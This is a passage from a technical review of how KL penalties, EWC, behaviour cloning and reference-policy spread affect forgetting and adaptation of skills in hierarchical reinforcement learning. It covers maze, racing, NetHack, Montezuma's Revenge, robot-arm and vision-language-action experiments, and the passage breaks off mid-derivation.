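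Hao and colleagues ran each method with three random seeds. An agent that learned from scratch never reached the goal, and neither did one that first cloned the demonstrations as a single policy without commands. SPiRL, with its frozen skills, reached the goal by slow, jagged paths made of right-angle moves. Skill-Critic learned to move diagonally and to adjust its speed through the turns.

They also varied the target divergence. Reward rose as the target went from 10 to 20, 50 and 80 nats, possibly because a higher target lets the skill make large changes on more of its steps. Turning a full-speed move by 45 degrees shifts the mean action by about 0.77, which gives a divergence of 118 nats under the Gaussian formula at σ = 0.05. If it changed nothing else, the skill could make such a turn on about 8% of its steps with a target of 10 and on about two-thirds of them with a target of 80.

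The racing task uses one 1,200-metre corner in the driving simulator *Gran Turismo Sport*. The demonstrations are 40,000 runs by the game's built-in controller, which starts at random points in the corner and follows a deliberately slow line. The agent has 60 seconds and earns a point for each tenth of a second it spends past the finish. Skill-Critic finished sooner than the agent with frozen skills, so it earned more reward.

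The agent with frozen skills also hit the corner wall consistently. Hao and colleagues attribute this partly to distribution shift, since its skills were learned from slow driving and could not take the corner at higher speed. Here, a shift caused by the planner did harm even though the skills had not changed. Fine-tuning the skills reduced both the contact with the wall and the time taken.

Joint training can clearly produce useful adaptation, but the maze ablations show that it can also destroy skills. It is harder to tell how much of the old behaviour survives a successful run. Hao and colleagues say that Skill-Critic does not forget how to solve the maze, but their evidence is that it solves the new one. A skill could improve in the diagonal tunnels while getting worse in parts of the old mazes that the new task never uses, and the score would not reflect the decline.

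Studies of single policies reach different conclusions about the value of a KL penalty, probably because pretraining serves different purposes in them. *FDPP* (2025) fine-tunes robot policies on a reward learned from human preferences. In a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block, a large penalty weight allowed little change, while a small one let the policy fit the preferences but forget the original task. The new reward didn't include that task, so only the penalty kept the policy able to do it.

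In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), by contrast, a robot that navigates around obstacles performed better without the KL penalty, probably because the policy could then adjust to obstacle layouts that were rare in pretraining. The designers still restrained the policy by freezing part of the network and limiting the size of each update. The navigation reward covers what the designers care about, so penalizing the policy for adjusting to rare layouts mostly hurts performance. A grip limit is more like the block-pushing case, because the reward for binning tiles doesn't account for it.

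### The spread of the reference

Hao and colleagues also tried three values of σ in the maze with diagonal tunnels, again with three seeds each. They report the natural logarithm of σ, and because the divergence depends on 1/σ², small changes in the logarithm greatly change the penalty.

| ln σ | σ | Divergence for a shift of 0.1 in one component | Divergence for a shift from corner to corner | Result in the maze |
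|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 110 nats | 88,000 nats | Too little exploration to improve the skills |
| −3 | 0.05 | 2 nats | 1,600 nats | Improves the skills and reaches the goal |
| −1 | 0.37 | 0.04 nats | 30 nats | Forgets the earlier skills and misses the goal |

The last two columns of figures assume that the skill and its reference have equal spreads. At −5, a target of 80 nats permits an average shift of only about 0.09, which is far too little for a diagonal move. At −1, even the largest possible shift in the mean produces a divergence of only 30 nats, so changes in the mean alone can never bring the average up to 80. If the target in this experiment was 80, as in the main one, the algorithm would have kept lowering α_a until almost no penalty was left. The average divergence would have stayed well below the target even as the skills disappeared.

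The experiment does not isolate the penalty, though, because σ also affects how randomly the agent acts. The skill's own spread is σ plus a learned amount. With σ at −1, the noise in each velocity component is at least 0.37 on a scale from −1 to 1. This could make a narrow corridor hard to follow even if the mean action were right, so the noise may explain some of the failure.

A skill with the same mean actions as its reference, but about nine times the spread in both components, would also have a divergence of roughly 80 nats. The average divergence alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a skill has learned a new movement or become erratic.

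Hao and colleagues also tried replacing the skill's KL penalty with a bonus for random actions, which is standard in the algorithm they built on. The agent then explored the long maze inefficiently. Penalising the skill for straying from the demonstrated behaviour evidently helps, even in a maze where that behaviour isn't good enough.

The racing task uses a separate spread for each control, with ln σ at −4.5 for steering and −3.5 for the throttle and brake. At those values, a target of 80 nats allows a steering change of about 4.2 degrees out of a maximum of 30, or a throttle change of 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1. The same target therefore allows quite different changes in different systems, so a figure in nats means little without the spread.

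Within each system, σ is the same in every state, so the penalty for a given shift is the same whether or not the pretraining data covered that state. A shift of 0.1 adds 2 nats both in a corridor like those in thousands of demonstrations and in a diagonal tunnel, where the reference policy has only right-angle moves to extrapolate from. Raising σ to allow learning in the tunnels therefore weakens the penalty in the corridors by the same factor. Letting the reference policy learn its own spread could separate the two cases, but only if it learns to be less certain away from its data.

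### A frozen skill with a learned correction

A designer can also adapt an agent's behaviour without retraining its skills. In ReSkill, the system described in *Residual Skill Policies* (Rana, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a frozen pretrained skill outputs an action at each step, and a second low-level network adds a correction. This residual policy takes the state, the command and the skill's action as input, and it learns together with the planner.

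The demonstrations come from simple hand-written controllers that push or grasp an object on an empty table. Rana and colleagues then test a simulated arm on four tasks that differ physically from the demonstrations and that the original controllers can't solve. ReSkill learns faster and reaches a higher final performance than all the baselines, including an agent that first cloned the demonstrations and could then change freely through reinforcement learning.

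ReSkill solves the reuse problem by keeping the skill frozen, so other planners can still use it. But it doesn't preserve a limit on behaviour, because the arm carries out the sum of the skill's proposal and a correction, and Rana and colleagues intend the correction to give the agent full control over its actions. If the skill proposes a gentle grip, a large enough correction can make it a hard one.

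The design does make a skill easier to monitor, because the correction directly measures how far the arm has departed from its pretrained behaviour, in every state and in physical units. A designer could cap the correction's size, and the cap would apply equally at the table edge and in the middle, which an average target can't guarantee. But the cap would keep the arm close to whatever the frozen skill proposes at the edge, even if the proposal is bad.

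### Dividing the divergence between planner and skill

Hao and colleagues penalise the two levels separately, and acknowledge that this makes the combined result harder to analyse. An inequality that Salter and colleagues use, from earlier work by Tirumala and colleagues, shows how the two penalties relate to the behaviour of the whole agent. Let p(a | s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, averaged over the planner's commands, and let μ₀ and p₀ be the reference versions of the planner and the whole agent. Then

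KL(p(a | s) ‖ p₀(a | s)) ≤ KL(μ(z | s) ‖ μ₀(z | s)) + E[ KL(π(a | s, z) ‖ π₀(a | s, z)) ],

where E averages over the commands the new planner issues.

The proof expands the divergence between the new and old distributions over command-action pairs in two ways. Splitting off the command first gives the right-hand side, while splitting off the action first gives the left-hand side plus a term that measures how differently the two agents choose commands that lead to the same action. That term can't be negative, so the left-hand side can't exceed the right-hand side.

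The dropped term also shows when the bound is loose. Suppose two commands produce exactly the same push. The reference planner picks each half the time, while the new planner picks the first 90% of the time. The planner's term is then 0.37 nats, even though the arm's behavior hasn't changed.

The bound adds up these terms over the whole trajectory. The environment's dynamics are the same for both agents, so they cancel out. With Skill-Critic's maze settings, the target for a ten-step command is 1 nat for the planner and 10 × 80 = 800 nats for the skill, so nearly all the permitted change is in the skill. A 1-nat change in the planner can still greatly increase how often it issues a rare command.

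*HERAKLES* penalises the planner in a similar way. Its planner is a language model that chooses from a list of skills, and the KL penalty is meant to limit the planner's drift from the original model while letting it adapt as new skills appear. Such a penalty covers only the first term on the right, so it can keep the planner's choice of commands stable, but the skills behind those commands can still change.

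Salter and colleagues usually let the agent and its reference share one low-level policy, so π and π₀ are the same network. This common design choice makes the second term zero in every state and under every command, so the term penalizes nothing. A zero penalty is correct in their experiments because they freeze the shared network before the new task begins.

Now suppose a designer keeps the formula but unfreezes the shared network. Every update to the skill also updates its reference, so the KL term stays at zero however far the skill moves. When the two-weight gripper learns a hard grip at the edge, its divergence there is 1.84 nats measured against a frozen copy of the original skill, but zero measured against the shared reference. The penalty also fails in states the skill already handled, since changing w₁ would ruin the grip on blocks and the KL term would still be zero.

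If the planner's choices stay the same, the total penalty is also zero, even though the agent's behaviour has changed since pretraining, because the reference has changed along with it. Skill-Critic avoids this by measuring the skill's divergence from a separate frozen copy.

### How much should a reference policy observe?

A reference policy extrapolates less often if fewer of its inputs can take unfamiliar values. Salter and colleagues' theorem about input shift suggests this, but they also prove that, on average, a reference with more inputs can more closely imitate the behaviour it learns from. Choosing which inputs each network receives, which they call information asymmetry, therefore involves a trade-off between how expressive the behaviour is and how well it transfers.

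The one-weight gripper can't sense the edge, so a penalty on old data also restrains its grip there. For the same reason, it can't learn a better grip for the edge alone.

Salter and colleagues tested the trade-off in two simulated settings. In one, an agent learns from 4,000 scripted trajectories that visit two of five corridors in some order, and must then complete a sequence of two or four corridors. In the other, a robot arm learns from 17,500 trajectories of stacking two blocks with the lighter one on top, and must then stack four. After cloning, Salter and colleagues froze the skills and the planner's reference, and trained a new planner with a KL penalty towards that reference.

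They vary what the planner's reference observes, from the current observation alone to the last twenty steps. They also introduce APES (Attentive Priors for Expressive and Transferable Skills), which learns what to observe. APES starts with all twenty steps and multiplies each input by a learned number between 0 and 1. A further penalty encourages larger weights on a few inputs and pushes the rest towards zero.

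| What the planner's reference observes | Divergence left after cloning, corridors / blocks | Two corridors (expert: 1) | Four corridors (expert: 8) | Four blocks (expert: 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation | 0.81 / 0.75 | 0.00 | 2.96 | 2.05 |
| One step of history | 0.22 / 0.65 | 0.80 | 6.33 | 3.13 |
| Ten steps | 0.12 / 0.49 | 0.25 | 4.12 | 1.25 |
| Twenty steps | 0.11 / 0.47 | 0.15 | 3.79 | 1.10 |
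| Twenty steps, filtered by APES | 0.16 / 0.49 | 0.92 | 7.03 | 3.36 |

With more history, the reference imitates the cloned planner better, as the second theorem predicts. Its value on the new task peaks at one step of history and then falls sharply. APES does best on all three tasks. It attends mainly to the agent's recent actions, and in block stacking it gives almost no weight to the gripper's position. Salter and colleagues note that a weight close to zero doesn't remove an input completely, so their theorems apply to APES only loosely.

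To test whether shift was responsible, they started the new planner from a pretrained one, which reduces the initial difference between old and new experience. If shift is the problem, this should help the references with the most inputs. On the two-corridor task, it added 0.28 with twenty steps of history, 0.13 with one step and nothing with the current observation alone. The pattern was similar on the blocks task, though the largest gain there came with ten steps. The pattern was mostly absent on the four-corridor task, where the agent also gets rewards along the way.

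In the two-corridor task, a pretrained planner with twenty steps of history surprisingly reached only about 0.43, even though every sequence in the task also occurs in the pretraining tasks. Salter and colleagues attribute this to the network that estimates future reward, which had trained only on the new task and quickly led to poor behaviour outside the pretraining data. If they are right, early errors in the estimates of future reward can push a planner outside the pretraining data even when the solution lies within it. With unfrozen skills, those errors would also determine where the skills learn.

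Their analysis of individual runs also shows that divergence can be uneven. The planner diverged most from its reference in the hallway where the corridors meet. There the reference spreads its probability over several corridors, while the task requires a specific one. The pretraining data includes the hallway, so a large divergence doesn't by itself show that the agent has left that data. To detect that, a designer would also need to log how well the pretraining data covers the states the agent visits.

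These experiments vary only the inputs to the planner's reference, not the inputs to the skill. The theorem about shift applies to any network, so it should hold for a skill too, and Salter and colleagues do withhold some information from their skills. In block stacking, for example, the frozen skills never receive the positions of the blocks, so a new arrangement does not directly change their inputs. Whether fewer inputs would also protect a skill that keeps learning is an open question. Salter and colleagues leave fine-tuning the skills to future work and note that it would require dealing with catastrophic forgetting.

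## NetHack, Montezuma's Revenge and a robot arm: three penalties compared

Wołczyk and colleagues studied forgetting directly by letting the whole policy keep learning and comparing all three kinds of penalty. Each of their agents is a single policy, with no planner, that starts out competent in part of a task and then learns the whole task by reinforcement learning. The best penalty depended on whether the pretrained policy could already perform well in the first states it reached.

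### Early states and late states

Wołczyk and colleagues divide the states of a new task into CLOSE states, which the agent visits from the start of training, and FAR states, which it reaches only after it has learned to get through the CLOSE ones. Training on CLOSE states also changes what the agent does in FAR states, because it uses the same weights in both. By the time it reaches the FAR states, it may have lost the ability it gained in pretraining.

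"Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem" describes two ways a pretrained policy can forget skills during fine-tuning. One is a state coverage gap, where the policy is good in the later states of a task but has never trained on the earlier ones. For example, a robot can pick up and place an object, but the new task puts the object in a closed drawer. While the robot learns to open drawers, it forgets how to pick things up.

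An imperfect cloning gap arises when the pretrained policy is a slightly flawed copy of an expert that handles the whole task. The policy's errors compound, so the agent rarely gets past the early states. Training then corrects its behaviour in those states but damages its behaviour in later ones.

The simplest learning example from Wołczyk and colleagues has two weights, w and b. An agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple and then left to bring it home. It observes −c on the way out and +c on the way back, and it steps right with probability σ(w × observation + b). Pretraining covers only the way back. They found that the agent forgot more when c was small, because it then relied mostly on b, which affects both directions equally.

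Suppose c is 0.1 and both weights start at zero. Pretraining changes w and b in the ratio 0.1 to 1, so when the agent has learned to step left 98% of the time on the way home, as it should, the weights are about (−0.40, −3.96). It then also steps left 98% of the time on the way out, away from the apple. If further training on the way out raises the chance of a right step there to 90%, the same updates cut the chance of a left step on the way home from 98% to 12%.

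A stored-state penalty on the way home would prevent this and still let the agent learn. With weights of about (−31, −0.9), the agent steps right 90% of the time going out and left 98% of the time coming back. A visited-state penalty would hold the agent to its reference policy on the way out, where that policy walks the wrong way.

### NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game that generates a new layout for each run. The pretrained policy is a network with 33 million weights. Tuyls and colleagues trained it to imitate AutoAscend, a rule-based program that was the best NetHack bot at the time, using 115 billion steps of AutoAscend's play. The network scores about 5,200 points but rarely leaves the first level, whereas AutoAscend goes much deeper. This is an example of an imperfect cloning gap, where the early states are those on the first level.

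The game stayed the same between pretraining and fine-tuning, but fine-tuning added a reward, which is the increase in the game's score. Wołczyk and colleagues used a version of PPO, an on-policy algorithm, which learns from experience the current policy has just collected. They tested the final agents over 1,000 games.

| Training | Average score | Average dungeon depth |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
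| Fine-tuning without a penalty | 647 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuning with a stored-state penalty (behaviour cloning) | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuning with a visited-state penalty (kickstarting) | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Without a penalty, the agent lost almost 90% of its starting score and ended up slightly worse than an agent with no pretraining. With EWC, the agent lost less but still finished below the pretrained policy. Only the two penalties that compare the policies' outputs improved on the starting score, and kickstarting doubled it.

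Two details of the set-up complicate the ranking. The kickstarting coefficient began at 0.5 and halved about every 35,000 training steps, while the behaviour cloning coefficient stayed at 2. Some of kickstarting's lead may therefore come from its weakening penalty, which left the agent freer to change later in training. Wołczyk and colleagues also switched off the usual bonus for random actions in the runs with a penalty, so the penalty isn't the only difference between those runs and plain fine-tuning.

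### Montezuma's Revenge and a four-stage arm task

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player crosses a series of rooms full of traps, and rewards are rare. Wołczyk and colleagues pretrained an agent from Room 7 onward, then fine-tuned it on the whole game from Room 1. They used PPO with an extra reward for unfamiliar observations. The agent had a state coverage gap because the rooms before Room 7 were new to it.

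Under plain fine-tuning, the success rate in Room 7 dropped while the agent trained on the earlier rooms. It began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached Room 7 again, but never returned to its original level. With behaviour cloning or EWC, the success rate stayed close to that of the pretrained policy. With cloning, the agent also learned faster and achieved a better final result than with plain fine-tuning. EWC sped up learning too, but levelled off at a lower return. EWC preserved Room 7 performance about as well as cloning did, so its return was probably lower because it held back learning elsewhere.

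The robot task uses Meta-World, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. In each episode, the arm must hammer in a nail, push an object, remove a bolt from a wall, and push an object around a wall. The pretrained policy always succeeded at the last two stages but had never trained on the first two. Wołczyk and colleagues fine-tuned it with soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from past experience stored in a buffer as well as new experience.

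With behaviour cloning, the arm completed all four stages about 80% of the time. Plain fine-tuning performed almost the same as learning from scratch. After 100,000 steps, the success rate in the final stage had fallen to zero. The network still gave high probability to some of the right actions in part of the state space, so even partial damage to a skill can apparently make it useless.

To measure how much pretraining helped, they calculated

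forward transfer = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

where A is the success rate averaged over the whole of training and A₀ is the same average for an agent that learns from scratch. With two new stages before the familiar ones, forward transfer on the final stage was 0.17 for plain fine-tuning, 0.65 for EWC and 0.97 for cloning. With four new stages, the figures were 0.00, 0.62 and 0.97. The longer the agent spent on unfamiliar stages, the less an unprotected skill was worth when it finally got there.

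Further tests on the arm bear on skills in a hierarchy:

- Each stage had its own output layer, and the arm still forgot, so the damage must have come through the layers that the stages share. Giving each skill in a library its own output layer may therefore not be enough to protect it.
- When the familiar stages came first, the arm forgot nothing, and plain fine-tuning did as well as the penalties or slightly better. A planner that keeps calling a skill in its old situations may protect it in the same way, by giving it practice.
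- In a sequence where the early stages were copies of the late ones with every observation shifted by a constant, a shift of 0.01 caused no forgetting, 0.1 caused some, and 1 caused total forgetting. The early states do not have to look very different to do damage.
- The buffer for cloning held 10,000 samples, but even 100 kept the skill usable, with a larger dip at the start.

### Why kickstarting failed on both tasks

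Kickstarting failed completely in Montezuma's Revenge and on the robot arm, and Wołczyk and colleagues leave out its scores. They explain that kickstarting pushes the agent to match the reference policy in the early states of these tasks, where the reference had no training. In NetHack, the reference was worth copying in early states because it had cloned an expert that played them well.

For the robot arm, the reference policy was probably worse than an ordinary extrapolation. If each stage has its own output layer and pretraining covered only the last two stages, the layers for hammering and pushing were presumably close to their random starting values. Kickstarting would then have penalized the arm for departing from nearly arbitrary movements in those stages.

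Changing λ would not have solved the problem. A large λ stops the agent from learning the early stages. A small λ allows that learning, but the penalty doesn't cover the late states until the agent reaches them, and by then the agent may have lost the skill.

The same weakness appeared in NetHack, even though kickstarting performed best overall. Some parts of the dungeon contain Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Solving it brings no immediate reward but unlocks equipment that helps later. Wołczyk and colleagues saved 200 games at the point where AutoAscend first entered the puzzle, and had each agent continue from there. The agent with behaviour cloning kept the skill, because its stored data came from AutoAscend and included Sokoban throughout training. The kickstarted agent struggled to keep it, because its own early experience contained no Sokoban.

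But in full games, only the kickstarted agent scored above zero in Sokoban, and it scored just 0.04. The agent with behaviour cloning had preserved the skill but almost never got deep enough to use it. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest combining the two penalties. In a hierarchy, a stored-state penalty could protect a skill such as lift while the planner isn't calling it, and a visited-state penalty could cover the situations the planner has moved to, provided the reference behaves sensibly there.

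### How far the ranking applies to a planner and its skills

In all these experiments, the shift in visited states comes from the order of the task. The arm has to hammer before it can push, and once it has learned to hammer, it reaches states that pretraining covered. A jointly trained planner doesn't have to bring the arm back to such states. It may permanently move a skill to the table edge, and then the stored states come from a place the arm no longer visits.

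Wołczyk and colleagues also measure success differently. They are interested only in performance on the new task, and forgetting matters to them because it hurts that performance. Their success rate would be the same if the fine-tuned arm completed the same stages with twice the force.

This difference could reverse the ranking. Behaviour cloning did well in the state coverage gap because it left the agent free to change in early states while holding it steady in late ones. The table edge is equivalent to an early state, so behaviour cloning would leave the agent free to break a grip limit that the designer wants to hold there. Kickstarting failed because it restrained behaviour in unfamiliar states, but a grip limit needs that restraint if the reference policy is good in those states. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that any of these methods can do harm when the pretrained policy is poor,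 because they stop it from improving.

### Errors in the value function as a rival explanation

An early collapse may also have causes other than forgetting. Wexler, Sarafian and Kraus, in *Analyzing and Overcoming Degradation in Warm-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022), attribute the collapse to the value function, the network that estimates how much future reward an action will bring. In their account, the agent fails because it tries unfamiliar actions in familiar states.

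The researchers trained agents on simulated running and hopping tasks, then copied each policy into a new agent with an untrained value function. The new value function learned from 50,000 steps of the policy's behaviour before the policy began to change. Performance usually dropped sharply as soon as the policy started changing, and took around 500,000 steps to recover.

To find out why, they compared the pretrained policy's action with many randomly altered versions of it. The new value function ranked the original action at about the 52nd percentile on average, so its estimates barely distinguished a good action from an untested one. The value function from the original training, which had been trained on many worse actions, ranked it at about the 95th. A policy that follows the new estimates will drift towards untested actions. Starting with the old value function or the old experience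 reduced the drop.

This explanation fits NetHack and Montezuma's Revenge poorly. Wexler and colleagues saw the drop with SAC and two related algorithms but not with PPO or other on-policy methods, and the experiments on both games used versions of PPO. In NetHack, Wołczyk and colleagues had also trained the value function for 500 million steps before they let the policy change.

In the robot arm experiment, which used SAC, both explanations could be partly right. The value function had not been pretrained on the first two stages, so poor value estimates in those stages could have caused large, misdirected updates that also damaged performance on the later stages through shared weights. Pretraining the value function on all four stages and the policy on only two would help separate the two explanations.

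Value errors can harm a jointly trained skill even when the planner never leaves familiar states, so a log of the states visited would not show them. A penalty can help, but every constraint that Wexler and colleagues tried reduced the initial drop in performance at the expense of final performance.

### Does divergence on the new task predict forgetting?

Later work on larger models reports much less forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. They then tested the language model on unrelated benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. When the two methods reached similar performance on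 the new task, reinforcement learning left the old abilities nearly intact, and supervised fine-tuning did not. The reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty.

The best predictor of how much a model forgets that Shenfeld and colleagues found was KL(π₀ ‖ π) averaged over inputs from the new task, which has the same form as kickstarting's penalty. A quadratic curve in this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across runs in a small image-classification network, and 71% in the language models.

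In the same comparison, the distance measure used in EWC, weight change scaled by the Fisher matrix computed on inputs from the old task, explained only 58% of the variation in forgetting in the small network. In some runs the weights moved a long way without forgetting, and in others forgetting occurred after small movements. The comparison tested how well this distance predicts forgetting, so it doesn't show how well EWC works as a penalty. But it suggests that two skills with the same EWC penalty could have forgotten very different amounts.

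The link between new-task divergence and forgetting can't be a general law, because the two-weight gripper changes by 2.33 nats at the table edge without any change in how it grips blocks. The link seems to be a pattern in networks whose tasks share many weights, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't explain the mechanism. They also measured it on a fixed distribution of inputs. A planner changes that distribution during training, so the average divergence could fall just because the planner has moved to states where the skill changed less.

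They attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to the way it samples from the model's own outputs and makes the rewarded ones more likely. It therefore tends towards the policy closest to the original among all those that earn full reward. They prove this for a reward of 0 or 1 under idealised conditions. If the original policy succeeds with probability p, the nearest fully successful policy keeps the successful outputs in their original proportions and drops the rest, and its divergence from the original is −ln p.

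Reinforcement learning prefers small changes only among policies that earn the same reward, so this preference does not protect a limit that reduces reward. Suppose that at the table edge only a hard grip counts as success, and the pretrained skill grips hard 12% of the time. The nearest fully successful policy always grips hard, at a divergence of about 2.1 nats from the pretrained skill. A policy that sometimes grips gently earns less reward, so the preference does not favor it.

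*Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds a weaker link between divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets (about 27% of the variation in forgetting). It also finds less forgetting when supervised fine-tuning uses answers generated by a model trained with reinforcement learning, which is consistent with the claim in *RL's Razor* that the source of the training data matters.

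In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) trained a much smaller language model in several ways and measured how far the texts it generated had moved from the original model's. The texts from three runs had moved almost equally far, but those runs kept 83%, 95% and 99% of the original scores on two unrelated benchmarks. The run that kept 83% had trained hard on fixed answers, while the other two had trained on text the model itself produced.

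One of those two used on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates text and a teacher corrects it. This is close to kickstarting without a reward. The student ended up better than its damaged teacher on all three benchmarks. But when Nie had the student match the teacher's distribution one token at a time, as kickstarting does with actions, accuracy on the mathematics task fell from 45% before training to 4%. The only version that worked had the teacher write short continuations. This is a small study of one model, but it suggests that matching a reference step by step can fail even on the learner's own states.

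Reinforcement learning does not always preserve what a model has learned, either. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) trained a 3-billion-weight language model on tasks with several rounds of tool use, and kept every saved version. Throughout training, the current version failed on some held-out tasks that several earlier versions had solved. The NetHack agent, which also learned on-policy, is a more extreme case because it lost most of its score. Wołczyk and colleagues did not test models with more than a billion weights, so model size is one obvious possible explanation for the difference.

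### Robot models that take instructions

Vision-language-action models are large networks that take camera images and an instruction in words and output robot actions. They resemble a skill that follows a planner's commands, except that in these studies the experimenters choose the instructions. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained such models with reinforcement learning on a sequence of simulated tasks, mostly from the LIBERO benchmark. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights W₀ and learns a small addition BA, where B and A are thin matrices.

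*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) used imitation learning on the same benchmark, with two pretrained models, Pi0 and GR00T. The table shows how many percentage points success on a task fell, on average, after the model learned later tasks. In the replay column, the models also trained on stored data from earlier tasks.

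| Training | LIBERO tasks | No penalty | EWC | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with LoRA | Spatial | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with LoRA | Object | 1.0 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| Imitation, Pi0 | Object | 69.6 | 60.8 | −0.7 |
| Imitation, GR00T | Object | 75.2 | 76.6 | 0.4 |

The imitation results agree with those of Wołczyk and colleagues. Replaying stored data nearly eliminated forgetting, and EWC barely helped. The replay figures are for 1,000 stored samples per task. With 100 samples, the two pretrained models lost only about 10 to 20 points on average, while smaller models without pretraining lost 40 to 50.

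The reinforcement learning results are very different from those of 2024. Plain fine-tuning caused almost no forgetting, so EWC had little to prevent. EWC also made the models learn less, with final success on the Spatial tasks at 66% with it and 81% without it. Hu and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning slightly raised success even on tasks outside the training sequence.

They then removed parts of the recipe one at a time. Replacing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning increased the drop in performance on earlier tasks from 0.3 to 79 points, and removing LoRA increased it to 41. A network of 12 million weights lost 11 points and ended with an average success rate of 13%, far below where it started. They conclude that on-policy reinforcement learning is not enough by itself to prevent forgetting. This helps to reconcile their results with the collapse in NetHack, where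 the network was small and trained without LoRA. Wołczyk and colleagues found no clear effect of network size in the robot arm experiments, but they tested only networks of two to four layers, each 256 to 1,024 units wide.

Low rank doesn't seem to be what makes LoRA work. When Hu and colleagues raised the permitted rank to 512, the average rank of the changes was almost as high as in full fine-tuning, and the model still lost only 0.6 points. Full fine-tuning concentrated very high-rank changes in a few layers, while LoRA spread them more evenly.

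To explain the effect of network size, the researchers measured how strongly the new task's gradient pointed along weights that mattered for pretraining. They used the diagonal of the Fisher matrix to calculate this overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, and found 0.16 for the small network and 0.02 for the large one. A large network has many directions in which it can learn the new task without disturbing what it learned in pretraining.

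Those directions protect old behaviour, but a stored-state or Fisher-weighted penalty is also close to zero along them, as with the gripper's second weight. Neither study would have detected such a change, because both measure whether the robot succeeds at tasks and not how.

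## Robot hands and walkers: a reference policy that is confidently wrong

A visited-state penalty applies even in situations that pretraining never covered, but its strength there depends on how confident the reference policy is. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2021) showed in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that a reference policy cloned from demonstrations can be most confident where it has the least data. The penalty can then be very strong in unfamiliar states and pull the agent towards bad actions.

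The agents are simulated walking robots and a simulated robot hand, each controlled by a single policy with no planner. The penalty is a divergence with the new policy as its first argument, and it is subtracted from the reward at every step.

### Why confidence can grow away from the data

Skill-Critic's designers set the spread of the reference by hand. It is common instead to let a neural network output both a mean μ₀(s) and a standard deviation σ₀(s) for each action, and to fit both by maximum likelihood. For a recorded action a in state s, the loss is, up to a constant,

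ln σ₀(s) + (a − μ₀(s))² / (2σ₀(s)²).

For a given mean, this loss is lowest when the variance σ₀² equals the average squared error. The fitted variance therefore measures how much the demonstrators' actions scatter around the network's prediction, not how little data the network had.

If the demonstrators act consistently, the errors are small and training lowers the variance. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a network is large enough to reproduce every training example exactly. Once the errors are gone, only the first term still has an effect, and the variance falls towards zero faster and faster.

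The loss has no term for states outside the demonstrations, so the variance there is whatever the network extrapolates. *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (2022) calls this extrapolation arbitrary. Suppose ln σ₀ changes linearly with distance from the middle of the table, and the demonstrated grips have a standard deviation of 0.2 in the middle and 0.1 ten centimetres out. Extending that line gives a standard deviation of 0.05 at 20 centimetres and 0.025 at 30. If the demonstrators had been less consistent further out, the extrapolated standard deviation would have grown with distance instead.

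In Rudner and colleagues' experiments, the variance mostly collapsed. On the hand's door-opening task, it was small along the demonstrated trajectories and near zero elsewhere, where it kept falling as cloning continued. They attribute the collapse to the network using its limited capacity to fit the demonstrations. That explains why the variance is unreliable elsewhere, but not why it falls more often than it rises. One possible reason is that training lowers ln σ₀ at every demonstrated state, partly by changing weights in ways that lower it everywhere.

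The mean can also be wrong. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, point out that outside their training data, Gaussian policies of this kind typically collapse to the limits of the action range. The network's raw output becomes extreme, and the function that squashes it into the permitted range returns a value near one end. For a gripper, the ends are fully open and full force, so a reference cloned only from gentle grips could have a mean near full force at the table edge, with a tiny variance.

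### What a small variance does to the penalty

The Gaussian formula used for Skill-Critic assumed equal spreads. When the skill has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the reference has its own, the divergence for one action component is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²) / (2σ₀²) − ½.

Only the reference variance scales the squared gap in means. A gap of 0.3 therefore adds 4.5 nats when the reference has a standard deviation of 0.1, but 0.045 nats when it has a standard deviation of 1.0. These terms sum across dimensions, so a gap of 0.3 in each of the robot hand's 28 degrees of freedom would add 126 nats at the smaller standard deviation.

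Rudner and colleagues prove that the gradient of the training loss also grows without limit as the reference variance goes to zero. Their algorithm draws an action by passing random noise through the policy network, so a small change in the weights moves the action by a small amount. Three terms in the loss push on that action: its log-probability under the current policy, the estimate of future reward, and its log-probability under the reference. The last of these has the slope

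−(a − μ₀) / σ₀².

At a distance of 0.3 from the reference mean, a penalty with coefficient α has a pull of 0.3α when the reference variance σ₀² is 1, 30α when it is 0.01 and 300α when it is 0.001. The slope of the reward estimate isn't divided by σ₀², so the penalty outweighs it when the variance is small enough.

Lowering α doesn't solve the problem, because it weakens the penalty by the same factor in familiar states, as raising σ would in Skill-Critic. The oversized gradients may also harm behavior in familiar states. When several skills share a network, a few unfamiliar states could dominate an update and disrupt the grip on blocks, though these experiments don't test that.

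### A reference that becomes less certain with distance

Rudner and colleagues replaced the neural reference with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the action in a new state from the demonstrated actions in similar states. A function called the kernel defines similarity. Take the kernel exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two states and ℓ is a length scale. With a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and one noiseless demonstration of action a, the prediction at distance d is

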